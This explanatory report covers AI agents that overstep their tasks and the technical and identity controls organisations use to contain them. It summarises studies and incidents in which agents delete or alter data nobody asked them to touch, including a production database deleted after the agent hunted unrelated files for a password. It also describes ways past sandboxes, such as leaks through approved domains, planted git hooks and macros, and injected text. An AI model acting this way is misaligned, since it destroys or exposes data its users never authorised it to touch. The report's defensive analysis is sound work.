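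Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios in which an agent could complete a harmless request safely but its surroundings tempted it to do more. They ran these about 7,500 times on four agent products, also without approval prompts. *SNARE* (2026) reports 10,000 similar runs, with scenarios adapted to provoke overreach. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents file-management jobs in real code projects, such as deleting a named file or moving code from one file to another.

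| Study | What counted as a failure | Rate across agents and models |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Changing the wrong object, or changing more than necessary | 27.0–46.3% of all runs, 55.8–67.8% of runs in which the agent acted |
| Qu and colleagues | Any change outside the request, or reading sensitive files without authority | 0.2–27.7% |
| *SNARE* | Unauthorised actions on a harmless request | 4.8–57.2% |
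| Do and colleagues | Deleting a file nobody asked the agent to delete | 8.0–24.0% (file-management jobs, two harnesses) |

None of these figures predicts how often an office agent will do damage, because the researchers chose situations in which an agent was likely to go wrong. Most of the overreach they counted was also less serious than losing a database. Qu and colleagues checked 50 of their automatic verdicts by hand and found that about a quarter of the runs marked as failures had not failed. Ji and colleagues mostly used small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and Do and colleagues used models from 2025, including GPT-5. The comparisons within each study are more useful than the headline rates.

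The clearest of these has to do with how precisely the user names the target. In Ji and colleagues' tests, when the request identified exactly one object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe and successful. When the request used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", that share fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% of these runs the agent changed something it should have left alone. It usually picked a plausible candidate without asking which one the user meant. An employee who asks an agent to remove "the outdated version" of a contract is making the same kind of request.

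Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). A careful human operator would presumably slow down when a shared or live system was at risk, though Ji and colleagues did not test this. They suggest that developers should train models to ask when the target is unclear, because rewarding completed tasks favours action over restraint.

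An agent's behaviour depends on its harness as well as its model. One small OpenAI model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness and in 10.5% of runs in another harness, OpenCode. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source harness that tends to stop and ask. OpenHands still finished more of its tasks, 74.8% compared with 69.9% for Claude Code, averaged over the models the harnesses shared.

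The worst result in *SNARE*, 57.2%, also came from OpenHands, but with a different model, GLM-5, so choosing OpenHands does not by itself make an agent safe. As with prompt injection, a buyer needs results for the exact set-up it plans to use.

The rate of unrequested deletions also depends on the type of job. With the same two harnesses and three models, Do and colleagues found them in at most 0.5% of runs when agents wrote code and in 8.0% to 24.0% when they managed files. In the file-management jobs, the agents also altered unrelated files in 1.0% to 21.5% of runs. Alterations can be worse than deletions because they are easier to miss. Railway's *Backups* page, for instance, describes daily backups that are kept for six days, so a wrong figure that goes unnoticed for a week will be in every daily copy.

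Developers report that their newer models take fewer destructive actions. In Anthropic's test of destructive behaviour on live systems, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 (the PocketOS model) 8.2% and the later Mythos Preview 0.8%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic also says that reckless and destructive actions are substantially reduced in Opus 4.8. OpenAI's score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to a copy of its results published by OwnYourAI.

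By OpenAI's own account, its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, continues the trend and is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The flags also cover misbehaviour other than destructive actions.

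Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If so, reminding the model of its limits may achieve little.

In another experiment, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that step and let models continue from there. Opus 4.6 took a destructive step in about 40% of reruns of its own sessions and Mythos Preview in about 15%, according to the Claude Code page that accompanies the same summary. The same model will therefore often behave well in a situation that has already led to damage, so an organisation that tests an agent before granting access can miss the problem. At a rate of 40%, five trials in a row would all be clean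 about 8% of the time if the runs are independent.

### Whether people make the same mistakes

Defenders of agents can fairly reply that people delete production databases too. Ji and colleagues modelled some of their tasks on a deletion at the software company GitLab in 2017, before anyone used AI agents of this kind. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer lost live data through the same API call. The customer's plea for help on Railway's forum, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), describes finding two volumes in conflict, deleting one to fix the problem and discovering that it was the wrong one. The customer presents this as a personal mistake, though an agent may have helped.

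Far larger errors have happened without an agent. In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund with $124 billion in assets, and Google Cloud's chief executive accepted the blame. Without a backup at another company, the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

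Whether data can be recovered depends on how it was deleted, regardless of who deleted it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another thread on Railway's forum, a children's science-education business that lost its data to a command run inside the database asks for the kind of rescue PocketOS received. A reply points out that the case is very different, because PocketOS lost a whole volume and Railway keeps snapshots for that situation. If the PocketOS agent had emptied the database from within, the rescue might have been much harder.

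| Case | Cause | Missing barrier | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Agent deleted a volume to fix a login problem | Narrow token, confirmation, delay before deletion | Production database and its volume backups | Apparently complete, about two days later |
| Railway customer, April 2026 | Customer deleted the wrong one of two volumes | Delay before deletion | Production database | Forum lists the request as solved |
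| Science-education business, 2026 | Accidental command inside the database | Backup in the customer's dashboard | Production data | Unresolved when the customer posted |
| Australian fund, 2024 | Google Cloud deleted the fund's systems | Protection of Google's copies in other regions | Everything stored with Google | Backup held by another company |

In all four cases a single mistake reached live data, and recovery depended on a copy it had not affected. These weaknesses belong to the organisation or its supplier, and would be worth fixing even if agents did not exist. But the cases do not rule out that an agent is more dangerous than an employee with the same login.

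One difference is that an agent can go from meeting an obstacle to deleting data before anyone knows about the obstacle. A person would have needed time to search for a token, look up the command and type it, and might have had second thoughts or mentioned it to a colleague. The nine seconds don't illustrate this well, because Railway would have carried out the same request just as fast for a person.

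An agent with the same login as an employee may find more data that the login allows it to destroy. The PocketOS agent, for example, had a login problem in staging and searched unrelated files for a password without being asked, which a developer probably would not have done.

The hardest question to answer is whether agents destroy data more often than people do, because the studies above give rates only for agents, with no people doing the same tasks under the same conditions. Abdelwahab asserts, without measurements, that people know why they are running a command, understand that production differs from staging, and stop to ask for help after a mistake, while agents tend to carry on. Ji and colleagues' finding that agents barely react to the possible damage fits part of his claim, but people misjudge targets too, as the customer who deleted the wrong volume did.

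An agent with a lower error rate than an employee may still destroy data more often, because it may take far more actions. Suppose an employee makes one destructive mistake in every 10,000 actions and takes 50 actions a day, while an agent makes one in every 20,000 and takes 2,000 a day (all invented figures). The employee would destroy something about once every 200 working days and the agent about once every ten. To know whether an agent is safer than the person it replaces, an organisation would need both error rates, the number of actions each takes and the size of the typical loss.

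## Limits on folders, code and network connections

Few organisations know how often their employees or agents make destructive mistakes, but they can limit the damage an agent's mistake can do by restricting which files it can open, what its code can change and where it can send data. These restrictions apply even when the model does not follow the instructions in its prompt.

### Five restrictions and what enforces them

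The strength of a restriction depends on what enforces it. Often the agent product itself does this by comparing each file request with a list of permitted folders, but that check covers only requests made through the product's own file tools. The operating system can restrict every program the agent starts, including scripts the agent has just written. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and code inside it cannot reach the real computer's files unless someone shares them with it. *Choose a sandbox environment*, Anthropic's guide for Claude Code users, rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. A harness does not provide isolation by itself, as OpenAI points out, so a buyer has to ask what enforces each limit.

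| Restriction | What usually enforces it | Harm it prevents | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder allowlist (the agent can open only listed folders) | The application or the operating system | Leaks of, and damage to, all other files | Anything inside the listed folders |
| Read-only access | The operating system or the document store | Changes and deletions | Leaks |
| Working copy in place of the original | A folder allowlist that leaves out the original | Damage to the original | Leaks from the copy, and errors that someone copies back |
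| Sandbox for code | The operating system or a virtual machine | Damage by scripts to the rest of the computer | Damage to files shared with the sandbox |
| Egress control | A proxy, a program outside the sandbox that all its traffic must pass through | Transfers to unapproved addresses | Transfers through an approved address |

Of these limits, the folder allowlist protects confidential data the most, because an agent cannot leak files it cannot open. *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, from the US college Dartmouth, advises users to connect only the folders a task needs and to keep financial records and passwords out of them. The allowlist's weakness is that it depends on the person who chooses the folders. An employee who connects the whole Documents folder to save time excludes very little, even though they have followed the procedure.

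Read-only access is hard to arrange. Connecting a folder to Cowork lets the agent read, change and permanently delete the files in it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. An organisation could make the folder read-only for the employee. This should also restrict an agent running on the employee's laptop, because it works under the same login, but it would stop the employee from editing the files.

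Giving the agent a working copy protects the original files from accidents while it works. The employee copies the files into a folder made for the agent, connects only that folder and later moves the finished work back. Anthropic recommends using a dedicated working folder and keeping backups. However, the copy contains the same secrets as the original, and someone has to compare the two versions before replacing anything. If the reviewer misses a wrong figure, it will still end up in the original.

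### One read, one write and one command in Claude Cowork

Suppose an insurer's employee runs Cowork in a local session, connects a folder of March claims and asks it to summarise them and correct any wrong totals. The agent will read files, change some of them and probably run a script.

To read a spreadsheet, the model sends a request to the harness. In a local session, the part of the harness that handles the request, the agent loop, runs directly on the laptop rather than in a virtual machine. The Claude app checks that the spreadsheet is in a connected folder, opens it and passes its text to the model. If the model requests a file in the neighbouring personnel folder, the app should block the request. This check is the main barrier because the employee's login can open both folders.

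A correction to a total goes through the same check, and the app then changes the original file. The check covers only the file's location, so it doesn't catch a wrong total. Cowork asks the user before it permanently deletes a file. Anthropic describes this protection only for deletion, so a prompt may not appear when the agent overwrites a good file with a bad one.

To add up 300 spreadsheets, the agent may write a script. Anthropic runs such code in a Linux virtual machine on the laptop, which the laptop's own virtualisation software (Hyper-V on Windows) separates from the main system. A faulty script that wiped the system folders would therefore wipe the virtual machine's, not the laptop's. The virtual machine also filters its own network traffic and limits which system functions the code can call. It does much less to protect the March claims, because the script needs access to those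 files. In PromptArmor's demonstration, code inside the virtual machine uploaded a file from the connected folder.

Claude Code treats file tools and commands in a similar way, and its documentation suggests why Anthropic uses two kinds of barrier. Built-in file tools don't start arbitrary code, so Anthropic can control them with rules about paths. A shell command can do almost anything, and an application can't reliably predict what it will do by reading it, so it is safer to isolate the command.

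The division is reasonable, but the file tools then depend on a path check that is easy to get wrong. A check that looks only at how a path begins would let an agent with access to "Claims" open "Claims-Legal". A shortcut inside a permitted folder may also point to a file outside it. The remedy is to work out where a path leads before deciding whether to allow access, as Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, does.

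Plugins and desktop extensions can bypass the folder check by installing helper programs on the laptop that run with the same permissions as any other program the employee starts. These programs are called local MCP servers, after the protocol they use to offer tools to an agent. Administrators can disable them on managed computers with two device settings.

The other is computer use, where the agent reads screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic warns that no sandbox separates the agent from what is on the screen, that it can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders through any app the user approves, and that deletion protection does not apply. Customers on the Team and Enterprise plans cannot use this feature in ordinary Cowork tasks, but they can use it in Anthropic's newer product, which merges chat and Cowork, once an owner of the company's account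 turns it on. Anthropic's statement that Claude can open only connected folders therefore applies to the file tools but not to everything the agent can do.

### Connections that the network setting does not cover

Enterprise customers of Cowork start with a setting called "no network access". It stops the code the agent runs from connecting to anything, but several other tools can still connect. The name could easily lead an administrator to think the agent is offline.

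| Way out | Does the network setting cover it? | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Code the agent runs | Yes | The sandbox or virtual machine |
| Web fetch, which opens a page | No | It opens only search results and addresses the user has shared |
| Web search | No | An owner can switch it off |
| Connectors | No | Settings for each connector and its tools |
| Claude in Chrome, which works in the user's own browser | No | A separate switch, and a blocklist of high-risk sites |
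| The browser inside the Claude app | Unclear | A separate switch, and the same blocklist |
| Local MCP servers | No | The device settings that disable them |

Anthropic documents these exceptions in its guidance for Team and Enterprise customers. Its architecture overview instead describes web fetch as running on the laptop during local sessions, subject to the organisation's network settings. Until Anthropic reconciles the two accounts, administrators should plan for the possibility that those settings don't restrict web fetch.

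The limit on web fetch should stop an agent from leaking text inside a web address it has made up. Search can still leak data, because the search terms leave the organisation. An agent that searches for a patient's rare diagnosis and home town has disclosed that information even if it never opens a result.

The browser deserves more attention than either. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* points out that Cowork's code runs in a virtual machine, while its Chrome integration uses the employee's real browser, with the cookies that keep the employee logged in. An agent using that browser can read a stranger's web page in one tab and open the payroll system in another. Anthropic has since added a browser inside the Claude app, and it strongly advises against using either browser to handle sensitive information.

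Cowork reads its network settings when a session begins, so if an administrator switches off network access after an alarm, the change applies to later sessions but not the current one.

### On the laptop or in the provider's cloud

In a cloud session, the agent loop and the code both run in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic creates the sandbox for that session and destroys it afterwards. The sandbox cannot reach private or internal network addresses, so hijacked code in it can't move on to the customer's other systems. Its traffic leaves through a proxy that the code cannot reconfigure. The tokens for the company's connectors stay outside the sandbox, and the tokens inside it expire within hours. For local sessions, Anthropic mentions network filtering in the virtual machine but does not promise to block internal addresses, and the laptop may well be on the company's network.

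Cloud and local sessions protect the original files about equally. In both, the Claude app on the laptop checks the connected folders, and an agent that corrects a claim total changes the same spreadsheet on the same disk. Anthropic acknowledges that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, not what Claude reads or does.

The two arrangements differ more in how much data leaves the laptop. In both, the model receives the text of any file the agent reads. But a local script can add up figures from 300 spreadsheets on the laptop and return only the total, whereas a cloud session has to copy the spreadsheets to Anthropic's servers before it can process them with code. If the Claude app goes offline, the cloud session loses access to the laptop but can keep working with the data it has already fetched.

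Customers' security software can't monitor cloud sessions. For local sessions, Anthropic has a trial feature that runs the customer's monitoring program inside the virtual machine.

A hospital that mainly worries about hijacked code spreading through its own network has some reason to run the agent's code in the cloud. One that must keep bulk records off a supplier's servers has a stronger reason to run the code on a laptop, provided the hospital also limits what the model reads.

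### The command sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code can confine commands using restrictions built into the operating system, without a virtual machine. These restrictions also apply to any program a command starts. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands can by default write only to the working folder and its subfolders, but they can read almost the entire computer. They can connect only to approved domains, and Claude Code prompts the user when a command requests a new one.

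These defaults guard against damage better than against leaks. The PocketOS agent, which ran in a different product, found the password it used in a file unrelated to its job. Claude Code's defaults would have let a command read such a file unless it was in one of the few blocked folders. Only the domain list could then have stopped the agent from reaching the hosting company, and a developer who works with that company every day might already have approved its address. Blocking reads outside the project takes a few lines of settings, and an organisation with passwords on its developers' laptops should add them.

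The domain list also has a gap, because the proxy checks the name of the requested site but does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that data could be stolen through a broad domain such as github.com, and that code may be able to disguise its true destination. PromptArmor's upload to the attacker's own Anthropic account exploited a similar weakness. A company can instead use its own proxy to decrypt and check the traffic, but it then has another sensitive system to run.

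The sandbox can also be off when people think it is on. If it cannot start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Cowork, by contrast, stops running commands when its virtual machine is unavailable. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. Employers can turn off both fallbacks. They should also check which settings apply, because Claude Code combines the lists of writable folders from the company, the user and the project, so a developer can extend a list the company meant to be final.

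Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. At that rate, a developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight. Fewer prompts help safety as well as speed, because people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. But the figure doesn't measure leaks or deletions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many users it covers or over what period. One of the sandbox's two modes reduces prompts by letting commands change files in the working folder without asking. This leaves the project less protected than before, so it needs a backup or a version history.

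Anthropic is less precise about how much the sandbox slows work, describing the effect as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower. Some tools don't work inside the sandbox, including Docker, which developers use to run packaged software. Anthropic suggests running Docker outside it, but each such exception weakens the sandbox's protection.

Any sandbox with network access can still leak data the agent can read, as Anthropic acknowledges in its current guide for Claude Code. The company's 2025 claim that sandboxing ensures that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated" was therefore too strong. Anthropic also says in the guide that the command sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work, because the file tools and helper programs run outside it. To put everything behind one barrier, a company has to run all of Claude Code inside a virtual machine, a container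 (a lighter form of isolation) or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a beta tool that applies the same restrictions to the entire program.

### A separate Windows account for the agent

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the agent workspace, a preview feature of Windows that gives each agent its own account and a separate session alongside the user's. Windows applies that account's permissions to the files the agent opens, so the operating system enforces the limit, whereas in Cowork an app does.

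The limit is crude, though. An agent can get read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user can choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent, but not for each folder. The agent can also open any folder that every user of the computer can open. An employee who wants to share only the March claims would therefore share far too many files, although the limit would be enforced more firmly than in Cowork.

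Microsoft's newer system, Execution Containers, aims for limits that are precise as well as firm. Microsoft previewed it in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) and made it generally available on 7 October 2026. A developer lists the files and network addresses an agent needs, Windows enforces the list, and the agent cannot edit it. The Windows blog post *Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent can change the site's files but has read-only access to the live server's settings, an option that connected folders in Cowork lack. Windows blocks any attempt to change those settings, even if the agent identifies this as the quickest way to finish.

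Barriers of different strength can enforce the same list. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* describes a light container for single programs, a separate Windows account for agents that use the screen, a Linux environment, and an experimental small virtual machine. The virtual machine isolates risky work more firmly but uses more of the computer's resources.

Drawing up the list is the hard part, because few people can name in advance every file a task will touch. According to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, developers can use a learning mode that blocks unlisted access and records each attempt, or a permissive mode that records the attempt but allows it. If a team forgets to turn off permissive mode, the list won't stop the agent from accessing anything.

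OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot already support the containers, but administrators cannot yet set their own limits on those agents through Microsoft's device-management service. Two days after the release, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft had promised this feature "soon". The system is also so new that it has little record of use under attack.

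### A gap in a file boundary

An agent confined to one folder can still cause harm outside it by leaving a file there that another program later runs. Software projects contain many such files. A git hook, for example, is a script that git runs automatically when a developer saves or shares work. If a hijacked agent plants one, the developer's computer may run it days later, outside the sandbox and with the developer's full permissions.

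Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks writes to git hooks and several similar files. On macOS it checks every write as it happens. On Linux it builds the list of protected files only when the agent starts, and Anthropic documents that the list does not cover anything created afterwards. An agent that downloads a second project during the session can therefore write hooks into it.

The warning comes with no automatic fix. Anthropic tells Linux users to review what the session created after each unattended run, and tells all users to block writes to the other places from which Claude Code loads its settings. Otherwise a confined session could change the rules for the next one. A company that wants agents to work overnight on Linux servers should set aside staff time for that review each morning, or discard each working environment after copying out the files it needs.

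Macros, small programs stored inside office documents, pose a similar risk. An agent confined to one shared folder could save a spreadsheet there with a harmful macro. If a colleague opened the file and allowed the macro, it would run under the colleague's login. A folder allowlist doesn't prevent this, because the agent only writes to a folder it is allowed to use.

### A task that needs both internal files and the web

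Suppose a hospital's purchasing office wants to know whether it pays too much for supplies. An agent would have to read 30 confidential contracts and look up current prices on the suppliers' websites. The task would combine private data, outside content and a way to send data out, which are the three conditions for a leak. A supplier would also have a motive to cause one, because the contracts show what its competitors charge.

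If the hospital removes web access, an employee has to save the price pages beforehand. A saved page can still contain planted text, which could distort the agent's report or make the agent damage the contracts. The text could not make the agent send the contracts out, as long as the hospital has also closed the connectors, browsers and other routes that the network setting does not cover. The hospital loses up-to-date prices, and the agent can no longer look up a product that the employee forgot.

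If the hospital removes the files instead, the agent can still collect public prices but can't access what the hospital pays. An employee would then have to read all 30 contracts and compare the prices, which was most of the work.

The hospital could split the task between two sessions. The first gets a list of product codes and web access, and produces a table of prices. An employee checks the table and passes it to the second session, which has copies of the contracts and no way to send anything out. Planted text might survive in the table, but a sentence would be hard to hide in a column of prices. Outsiders can learn a little about what the hospital buys from the product list, so it should leave out quantities and prices paid.

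This split is awkward in Cowork because web search and network access are set for the whole organisation rather than for each task. The hospital might need a second product, or a separate account, for the offline half. Whenever a contract mentions a product missing from the table, the employee has to go back to the first session. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight. If the split makes a ten-minute task take an afternoon, someone in the purchasing office may paste the contracts into a personal chatbot account, where none of the hospital's limits apply.

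## Whose permissions and passwords an agent uses

Folder limits in products such as Cowork apply to files on the user's computer. When an agent requests a file from a shared document store, the store checks the login sent with the request before granting access. The agent can use the login of the employee it is working for or a service account shared by many employees. The company can also give the agent its own identity and tie each task to the employee who started it.

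| Arrangement | Files that open | Name in the records | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Everything the employee can open | The employee's | Everything the employee can open or change, until someone ends the session or changes the password |
| Shared service account | Everything the account can open, whoever asks | The account's | Everything the account can open or change, until someone replaces its key |
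| Own identity, tied to the employee | Files that both the agent and the employee may open | Both names | The files for the current task, until the credential expires |

The last row applies to an intruder who steals a single credential. Someone who takes over the agent itself can wait for employees to start more tasks, then collect the files for each one.

### Borrowed logins

An agent on a laptop usually uses the employee's login. One advantage is that a junior clerk's agent cannot open the board papers if the clerk can't.

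The main weakness of letting an agent use a person's login is that the logs record the agent's actions as that person's. Suppose a partner at a law firm lets an agent use her login for the firm's document store and mailbox. If her account sends out a confidential client file, the firm cannot tell from the logs whether she, the agent or an intruder sent it.

In an August 2026 post, NIST, the US standards agency, warned against sharing credentials with agents. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese news report on the post, NIST sees credential sharing as a legal and privacy problem as well as a security one wherever an organisation must know who acted, as with financial transactions and medical information.

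An employee can give an agent access without handing over a password. Under OAuth, a widely used standard, the employee signs in on the company's usual page and approves the request, and the agent receives a token with limited permissions. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, industry coalitions have asked NIST for guidance on how an agent can act for a person without exposing that person's main credentials. However, OAuth doesn't make access records clearer unless the file store also logs which software held the token.

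### One request for a payroll file

Suppose a bank gives all its staff an agent that answers questions using internal documents. The agent runs under a service account that can read the payroll folder, because payroll clerks also use the agent. A marketing employee who isn't allowed to open that folder asks the agent what the head of sales earns.

A marketing employee asks the agent a question, and the agent requests the salary spreadsheet through its service account. The file store confirms that the account may read the folder and returns the file, and the agent puts the salary in its answer. The request contains nothing about the employee, so the store has no basis for refusing it.

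Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its wide permissions on behalf of someone with narrower ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical case in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's permissions. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action in them.

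The bank could instruct the agent never to discuss pay with other departments, but that relies on the model following the instruction. It could also add a filter to the agent's software that removes files the employee may not see. This is better, but a single bug in the filter would open the payroll folder to everyone. OpenAI recommends enforcing permissions at the resource itself, in this case the file store.

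If the agent has its own identity, the request can name both the agent and the employee, and the store can check both. The agent can then open a file only if the employee's permissions and its own both allow it and the task covers that file. The table shows the effect of the two sets of permissions.

| Request for the salary file | May the employee open it? | May the agent open it? | Store checks only the agent | Store checks both |
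|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing employee, staff agent | No | Yes | Opens | Refuses |
| Payroll clerk, staff agent | Yes | Yes | Opens | Opens |
| Payroll clerk, travel-booking agent | Yes | No | Refuses | Refuses |

Having the agent log in as its user would also have stopped the marketing employee. But it would have let the travel-booking agent open the salary file when working for the payroll clerk, because the clerk can open it.

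The double check works only when there is an employee to check. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user from agents that a schedule, an alarm or another agent starts. A scheduled overnight job has only its own permissions, so the bank should give each job a separate account with narrow permissions. It should also save the results where only people who may read the source files can open them.

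The store also has to repeat the check at every request. The Australian guidance warns that an attacker can exploit a system that checks permissions only at start-up. Shared memory can also let an agent bypass the check. If the staff agent retains salaries from a payroll clerk's session, it can answer the marketing employee without requesting the file.

An agent can disclose confidential information even when the user is allowed to open every file it draws on. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company can tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources. For example, a marketing employee may be allowed to open both the staff list and the departmental budgets. If one department has a single member, the two files together may reveal that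 person's salary.

### Credentials that last as long as the task

A file store can check an employee's rights only if the agent's request carries reliable evidence of who started the task. OpenAI recommends temporary credentials that a company issues for one task. A company might issue them, for example, when a payroll clerk asks the agent to compare March's overtime payments with the timesheets.

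1. The clerk signs in through the company's usual page. An identity system, separate from the model, registers the task: who started it, which agent will do it and which files it covers.
2. The system issues a task token and binds it to the clerk and to the running copy of the agent.
3. When the agent needs the overtime file, the harness exchanges the task token for a narrower one. The new token permits reading the March folder in one file store for, say, ten minutes.
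4. The file store confirms that the company's system issued the token, that the token is still valid and meant for this store, and that it covers the file. It also checks the current rights of the clerk and the agent.
5. After ten minutes the narrow token expires. If the task is still running, the harness requests another. When the task ends, the task token expires too.

The exchange allows the company to refuse access before the agent reaches the file. If someone plants text in a timesheet instructing the agent to fetch disciplinary records, the identity system will not issue a token for them, because the agent's task doesn't cover them. The agent would also need a new grant to correct the overtime file, because its token permits only reading.

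The short lifetime mainly limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. A one-year key stolen at a random moment will work for another six months on average, compared with five minutes for a ten-minute token. With a technique called DPoP, the agent's software also signs each request with a private key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it.

Making an access token expire quickly does little to protect against mistakes, because an agent can do a lot of damage in ten minutes. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the database in nine seconds. A token that covered only web domains would have prevented that deletion, however long the token lasted.

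Companies often struggle to make tokens narrow enough. NIST says the technology for tightly limited tokens exists, but that moving to modern systems doesn't automatically end overly broad access. A file store can enforce only the limits its designers built into it. If it can't restrict a token to one folder, the exchange in step 3 will produce a token that covers much more than March.

The company also has to know what the task needs. Under the rule of least privilege, a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish this when nobody can fully predict what an agent will have to do. If half the timesheets are in another folder, the agent must stop and request access. After enough interruptions, someone will probably grant it the whole payroll folder, which brings back much of the risk of the service account.

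According to @IT, NIST mentions a possible compromise in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance that limits what the agent can do. This works best for repetitive jobs, such as a monthly overtime check, where last month's files are a good guide to this month's. Whatever method a company chooses, the agent must not be able to extend its own permissions. The Australian guidance recommends prohibiting agents from doing so outright.

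### Passwords in files and conversations

A narrow token is of little use if the agent can also read a password with much wider permissions. Text that a model reads, including passwords, can reappear in an answer, a stored chat or a message to an outsider. According to @IT, NIST warns that long-lived keys can remain in plain text in settings files and logs, where an agent may find them and use them to widen its access.

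The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. The attackers can then carry out sensitive operations under a trusted agent's identity.

A company can keep credentials in a separate program, often called a credential broker. The model sends a request to open a file, the broker adds the access token, and the model receives only the file's contents. A planted instruction can't make the agent reveal the token, because the model never receives it. A hijacked agent can still request files through the broker, so the broker's tokens also need to give only limited access.

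Employees can undo this protection by pasting a password into the chat, and badly designed tools may ask for one. MCP, the protocol many agents use to reach tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets a tool ask the user for more information during a task. The protocol's documentation warns developers not to use elicitation for sensitive information, but employees may not know that. Staff need a rule against typing passwords into an agent's chat, even if the request looks official.

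### What to clean up before granting access

Checking both the agent's and the employee's permissions works only if those permissions are correct. Four kinds of leftover access could still expose the bank's salary file.

| Leftover | How it exposes the salary file | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Old sharing link | A link someone made for an auditor in 2023 still opens the file to all staff | Delete the link and give new ones an end date |
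| Group membership | An employee who moved from payroll to marketing is still in the payroll group | Compare each group with the current staff list |
| Missing file label | A rule that keeps agents away from pay data doesn't recognise the file | Label the payroll folder before relying on the rule |
| Stored secret | An old settings file contains the payroll system's password | Change the password, then delete the text |

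When a password is saved in a file, changing the password matters more than deleting it from the file. Copies may remain in backups, old versions and sent emails, and a new password makes all of them useless. The change can break programs that rely on the old password, so the IT department has to find those first.

Agents' own accounts need the same attention. The Australian guidance recommends that companies keep a register of approved agents, periodically check it against the agents actually running and deny access to any that are not on it. Otherwise an agent from a forgotten pilot project may keep its access for years.

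There is little good evidence on how common these faults are. Neither the Australian guidance nor NIST's concept paper gives a rate. Microsoft says oversharing is common but gives no count, and it sells the software involved. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank that read the public submissions to NIST on agent security, lists agent identity, limited credentials and least privilege among the most repeated requests. These requests don't show how often permissions are wrong, and companies that sell identity software have a commercial reason to make them.

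*NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, by the compliance firm Captain Compliance, reports that NIST's August post ends by advising organisations to check their existing access controls before they add agents. The firm may gain from such checks, but an organisation can do a first one cheaply by itself. If the bank picked 200 files at random from a store of two million and found six open to people who shouldn't have access, its best estimate would be that 3% of the store has this problem. The true figure would plausibly be between about 1% and 6%, or 20,000 to 120,000 files. That would be a good reason to postpone an agent that searches the whole store until the permissions are fixed, and a second sample would show whether the clean-up had worked.

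### Standards for agent identity in 2026

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 and asked for public comments on how to secure agents, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, published in May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worries about them hold back adoption. Commenters also largely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The summary is a record of opinion, so a company cannot certify a product against it.

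NIST is also working on agent identity specifically. The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues lists existing standards that companies could apply to agents:

| Standard | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| OAuth | Tokens that grant limited access |
| OpenID Connect | Proof of who has signed in |
| SPIFFE | A cryptographic identity for running software |
| SCIM | Creation, updating and removal of accounts across systems |
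| NGAC | Detailed access rules based on attributes of users and files |
| MCP | A common way for agents to reach tools, with OAuth for permissions |

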